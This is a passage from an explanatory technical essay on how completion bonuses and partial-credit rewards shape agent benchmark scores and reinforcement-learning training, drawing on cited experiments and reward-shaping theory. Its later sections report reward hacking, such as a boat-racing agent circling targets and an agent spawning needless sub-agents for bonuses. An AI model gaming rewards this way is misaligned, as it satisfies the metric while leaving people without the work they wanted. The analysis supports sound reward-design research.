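| Keep trying | 20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

A developer who selects by the combined score will choose the second prompt, which finishes 20 tasks but destroys half the progress on the other 80. If the score counted only completion, the developer would choose the second prompt even if it finished one task and damaged the other 99.

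A gate discourages some of these gambles. If a failure deletes the user's data and a gate sets the score to zero, the break-even chance of finishing at w = 0.5 rises from 18% to 30%. But a gate can't discourage them under completion-only scoring, because a failed run already scores zero. The designer would need to subtract points for the damage. With a deduction of 0.25, for example, continuing would be worthwhile only if the chance of finishing exceeded 20%.

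### How a large bonus directs effort

Developers also have to decide which tasks to work on. Suppose one improvement would raise the agent's score from seven points out of eight to all eight on some tasks. Another, which takes the same effort, would raise its score from one point to five on an equal number of harder tasks.

| Improvement | Gain per task, w = 0 | Gain per task, w = 0.5 | Gain per task, w = 1 |
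|---|---|---|---|
| From seven points to eight | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| From one point to five | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The better choice changes at w = 0.27. Above that weight, finishing the nearly complete tasks raises the score more. Users may want this, but a developer who always follows the score could neglect hard tasks for a long time, because early progress on them adds so little to it.

A bonus also favours tasks that are easy to finish. If the same effort could complete an easy task or bring a hard one from 0 to 0.8, the easy task gains 1 with or without a bonus, but the hard one gains 0.8 without a bonus and only 0.4 with w = 0.5.

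Economists have found related problems in pay schemes with thresholds. Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, found that managers tended to make accounting choices that lowered reported earnings when earnings were too low to trigger a bonus or already above the level at which the bonus was capped. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied salespeople at a software company whose commission rates rose with their sales. They gave customers larger discounts to close deals in the quarters that paid them best, which cost the company 6–8% of revenue.

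Agents can't copy these methods exactly, because they can't save points from one task for another. Developers can come closer by moving effort from tasks where an agent scores far below the threshold to tasks where it falls just short.

### Why pass/fail rewards can stall training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the result a number called a reward, and a training algorithm makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. A common algorithm for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. For attempt i with reward Rᵢ, it calculates:

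advantage = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group + a tiny constant)

The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If the reward is pass/fail and every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

On hard tasks, every attempt in a group often fails. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that a model with a 5% chance of passing will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups, and a model with a 1% chance will do so in 92%. They trained models on long command-line tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model without this training passed only 3.2% of them.

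In one of their groups, all eight attempts to repair a retail database scored zero under a pass/fail reward. Two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one built the entire database but never submitted it. A reward that includes progress can distinguish these attempts.

*Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, found a similar problem. Without partial credit, all attempts earned the same reward on 38% of its training tasks.

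#### The completion weight in training

Several recent training rewards have the same form as TheAgentCompany's score, but with a larger completion bonus. Hu and colleagues add a quarter of the final progress fraction to a reward of 1 for passing. *Bench2Robust* gives 1 for completion and at most 0.3 for partial progress, before adjustments for length and repetition. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds half the final progress fraction to a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by its maximum gives the equivalent completion weight.

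| Reward or score | Finished task | Unfinished task | Equivalent w |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tev* | 1.25 | 0.25 × P | 0.80 |
| *Bench2Robust* | 1 | 0.30 × P | 0.70 |
| *ProCredit* | 1.5 | 0.50 × P | 0.67 |
| TheAgentCompany | 1 | 0.50 × P | 0.50 |

When every attempt fails, GRPO's learning signal is almost the same with a large bonus as with no bonus. Each reward is then (1 − w) × P, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels (1 − w), apart from the effect of the tiny constant added to the standard deviation. A weight of 0.8 therefore gives almost the same advantages as a weight of 0, but a weight of 1 makes every advantage zero.

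Once the model begins to find complete solutions, the bonus for completion shifts training towards them. Suppose four attempts have progress fractions of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. With w = 0, the average reward is 0.56, so GRPO reinforces the attempt that reached 0.75. With w = 0.5, that attempt earns 0.375 and the average is 0.41, so GRPO slightly discourages it.

### Experiments with partial and all-or-nothing rewards

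Partial credit gives a model more to learn from, but the model may not finish more tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, comparing a reward for the fraction of tests passed (w = 0) with a reward only for passing every test (w = 1). They used three models and two training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Both algorithms compare attempts within a group, but RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each training run had 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step.

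The table shows the results on new problems. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all tests | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, all tests | Pass@16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
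| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the main GRPO experiment, agents trained with the partial reward learned faster at first, but the advantage faded. Their final pass@1 was about the same in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower in the other. Their pass@16 was lower in all four.

Li and colleagues also gave more weight to difficult tests, much as *InfraBench* gives more weight to difficult checkpoints, but this didn't help. Switching from the partial reward to the all-or-nothing reward after the first 256 steps didn't help either, giving the same pass@1 as the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

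#### When more passed tests do not mean a better attempt

The likely reason is that the fraction of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct. In one problem, the program had to multiply all the numbers in a grid except one and give the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt computed the entire, enormous product before dividing. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, but its method could never meet the time limit. Another attempt was closer to a correct method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the partial reward favoured the first attempt.

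Li and colleagues checked how often this happened by having a language model compare failed programs with a correct solution on 392 problems. In 318 of them, the group included both attempts that needed small repairs and attempts with an unsuitable approach. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best unsuitable attempt passed more tests than the best repairable one. These labels depend on the judging model, but a direct test of the training updates supports the explanation. When a group had no complete solution, an update based on partial rewards hardly changed the probability of a known correct program.

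This is a reason for caution when training on checkpoint scores, though checkpoints may work better than these unit tests. Unit tests often run the same program on different inputs, so a bad method can pass most of them. Checkpoints usually cover different parts of the work, so an agent that has correctly completed five of eight may be closer to finishing.

#### When the agent gets credit for progress

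Ma and colleagues studied agents that use simulated apps for tasks such as changing or disabling an alarm. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks, with three training runs for each method. The first method rewards only completion. The second adds half the final progress fraction to that reward. The third, ProCredit, gives the same total reward as the second but also credits progress to the turn in which it occurs.

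| Model size and test set | Completion only | Plus final progress | Progress credited by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| 9B, standard | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35B, standard | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| 4B, with unfamiliar apps | 46.5% | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| 9B, with unfamiliar apps | 60.8% | 62.2% | 63.9% |
| 35B, with unfamiliar apps | 66.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

Adding final progress to the reward changed the completion rate by between −1.7 and +2.0 points, which is often less than the variation between training runs. Crediting progress by turn improved the completion rate in all six comparisons. However, other completion-only algorithms did better than plain GRPO, and the best of them came within 0.2 points of ProCredit for the largest model on the standard test.

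ProCredit reruns the checks after each turn and calculates:

turn reward = 0.5 × (progress after the turn − progress before it)

When the score is updated after each turn, reading a list of alarms earns nothing, correcting an alarm's time earns credit for one check, and undoing the correction loses that credit. The training algorithm can then reinforce the useful turn more than the others. TheAgentCompany gives a score only once, at the end, so the score doesn't show which turns earned the points.

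The timing of rewards can also discourage an agent from finishing. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each turn of delay. At 0.95 per turn, a completion 20 turns away counts for 36% of its value. GiGPO, a method that used the same progress rewards with this discount, scored 57.0% on the standard test with the largest model, 18 points below plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened runs and caused agents to fail hard tasks. An agent could therefore learn to stop too soon even with a completion bonus of the right size.

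#### When completions are rare

Partial rewards look more useful in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the models rarely passed a task. The researchers gave a nine-billion-parameter model five attempts at each of 18 tasks from the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam.

| Training | Mean score | Share of attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 1 |
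| Pass/fail reward | 0.25 | 6% | 1 |
| Pass/fail plus progress, credited by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 2 |

Pass/fail training had no measurable effect. Adding partial progress raised the mean score, but the only evidence that it increased full completions is one extra completed task. Adding progress also reduced training compute from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours per step.

A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, improved more. After training with progress rewards, it passed five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three, but Hu and colleagues don't report results for a pass/fail version on the same tasks. A still larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, mostly became more reliable after they trained it. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, its single-attempt pass rate rose from 29% to 37%, while the share of tasks it passed at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%.

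The contrast with Li and colleagues' results probably has two causes. Their models could already solve many of the training problems, so the all-or-nothing reward often gave a useful training signal. Hu and colleagues had a better measure of progress. They built each task from a hidden correct solution, compared the agent's files with the correct state at every stage, and capped each stage's credit at the lowest score among its prerequisites.

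#### Paying failed attempts

Researchers disagree about whether failed attempts should earn any credit. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trained agents that operate apps through the screen and tested changes to their reward. Removing progress credit from failed attempts hurt performance most, but adding the same basic credit to successful attempts also hurt it.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for agents that search the web. Its method gives points for well-supported reasoning only if the final answer is correct. When every attempt could earn these points, some wrong answers scored above the group average and training reinforced them, especially early on, when correct answers were scarce.

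Progress may mean different things in the two settings, which would explain the difference. An agent that has opened the right app and filled in half a form is closer to completing the task, but a well-cited argument for a wrong answer may bring an agent no closer to the right one. Developers who reward partial progress should check that attempts with higher partial scores are easier to turn into complete ones.

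### Collecting rewards without finishing

A boat-racing game provides the best-known example of an agent that learned to collect intermediate rewards instead of finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, which gives players points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

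In *CoastRunners*, the agent could earn points indefinitely by circling its boat through the same targets. A bonus for finishing would have worked only if it exceeded the points the agent could collect by continuing to circle. Most benchmark checkpoints award points only once, so an agent can't raise its score by opening the same file a hundred times. It can still stop after the easy checkpoints, but the points it can earn that way are limited.

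Training rewards for language-model agents can recreate the problem. Hu and colleagues tested a reward that scored the agent's current progress after every turn instead of the change in progress. An agent that had reached 0.8 could earn 0.8 again on each later turn. The runs became longer, and more of them ran out of space before submitting.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) found a clearer case of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It trained agents to delegate work to sub-agents and gave a bonus for each sub-agent that succeeded. The main agent learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks.

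A reward can also give too much credit for trivial progress. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that prints one word but passes no tests therefore gets 60% of the maximum. This partial credit helps a model that often produces no output, but once the model can reliably print something, most of the reward no longer depends on solving the problem.

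Gates can help with this. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools, and rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgement, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

Another option is to penalise suspicious behaviour without rewarding its absence. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work could just rerun the same test. One part of its reward therefore subtracts a point for steps that match known tricks, such as repeated commands, and never adds one, so the agent can't raise its score through that part.

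### Which intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when designers can add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Adding such rewards is known as reward shaping, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A designer assigns each state of the environment a number, its potential Φ, and rewards each move from state s to state s′ by the change:

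shaping reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount per step, or 1 if there is no discount. Rewards of this form preserve the best policy. Without knowing more about the environment, the designer can't be sure that any other form will preserve it.

In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) describes an early experiment that rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles. If the reward is based on a potential, the agent loses as much by riding away as it gained by riding towards the goal, so a full circle earns nothing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the same explanation for the boat race, where the rewards for hitting targets were not based on a potential.

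#### Do checkpoint points meet the condition?

The progress fraction looks like a natural potential. It rises when an agent passes a checkpoint and, if the evaluator checks the current state, falls when the agent undoes the work. But the end of the run needs special treatment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the shaped total for a run of N steps is:

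shaped total = original total + γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of actions, but the final potential can. In Grześ's example, one ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the totals become 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the worse ending. To guarantee that the best policy stays the same, the designer must set the potential to zero wherever a run ends.

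Checkpoint points fail this condition because the agent keeps them. To meet it, an agent that stops at 0.6 would have to give back the whole 0.6 at the end, leaving only the reward for completion. Under the theorem, progress can therefore guide learning during a run but can't count in the final total. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time milestone bonuses stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which runs score highest.

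Failing the condition doesn't necessarily change the best policy. Ma and colleagues keep the final progress in their reward and state that the best policies stay the same when a task is solvable. This is true if the agent can be certain of finishing, because nothing can earn more than a completed task, but it isn't always true if finishing is uncertain. In the earlier example, where the agent has 0.6 and would fall to 0.3 after a failure, their reward makes stopping better if the chance of finishing is below 11%, whereas a completion-only reward always favours continuing.

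Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward changes the objective. Its larger bonus lowers the break-even chance to 6%, so it rewards the same choice as completion-only scoring in more situations. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, avoids the issue by using no intermediate rewards in its experiments.

A benchmark designer may intend to change the objective. If unfinished work has value, the best agent should stop before a reckless last step. The theorem matters more to a developer who cares only about completion and uses partial credit to speed up training. That developer should keep the progress term small, reward changes in progress, and choose between trained models by completion rate.

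### Giving up when a task is out of reach

The combined score also leaves out a run's steps and cost, so an agent gains nothing from the early stopping that Xu and colleagues noticed in GPT-4o. Their evidence is anecdotal, but GPT-4o had the lowest average number of steps they reported. Dividing each model's average steps and average cost by its completion rate gives its steps and cost per completed task.

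| Model | Steps per task | Completion rate | Steps per finished task | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.2 | 30.3% | 90 | $14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.9 | 11.4% | 350 | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 8.6% | 170 | $15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.0 | 7.4% | 311 | $43 |

GPT-4o used about half as many steps per finished task as Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the most, and Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes got stuck in loops or explored aimlessly, but it was still the cheapest because of its low price. Gemini 2.5 Pro took nearly twice as many steps per task as GPT-4o but far fewer per finished task, so short runs alone don't make an agent efficient.

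If extra steps can't undo earlier work, a developer who tunes the step limit on the combined score has no reason to lower it. To maximize that score, an agent with a 1% chance of success should continue for another hundred steps, whatever they cost.

Changing the completion weight won't fix this. Suppose that going on costs the equivalent of 0.1 points and can't lose any progress. Going on is then worthwhile if:

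q > 0.1 / (1 − (1 − w) × p)

For an agent with only 10% of the points, the break-even chance is 11% with no bonus and 10% with completion only. The weight hardly matters because the agent has so little partial credit to lose. A designer who wants agents to abandon hopeless tasks has to include the cost in the score or report it separately.

*Bench2Robust* reduces the training reward for completing a task by 0.02 for each step after the twelfth. A task finished in 30 steps gets 0.64 instead of 1, before any penalty for repetition. This reduction never takes the reward below 0.3, so even a slow completion gets at least as much as the best unfinished run.

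A length penalty discourages wasted steps but doesn't reward an agent for recognising that a task is impossible. *Bench2Robust* trains agents on some tasks they can't complete, and its reward has no positive term for stopping correctly on them. The paper relies on separate rules to teach agents to stop after trying the available routes.
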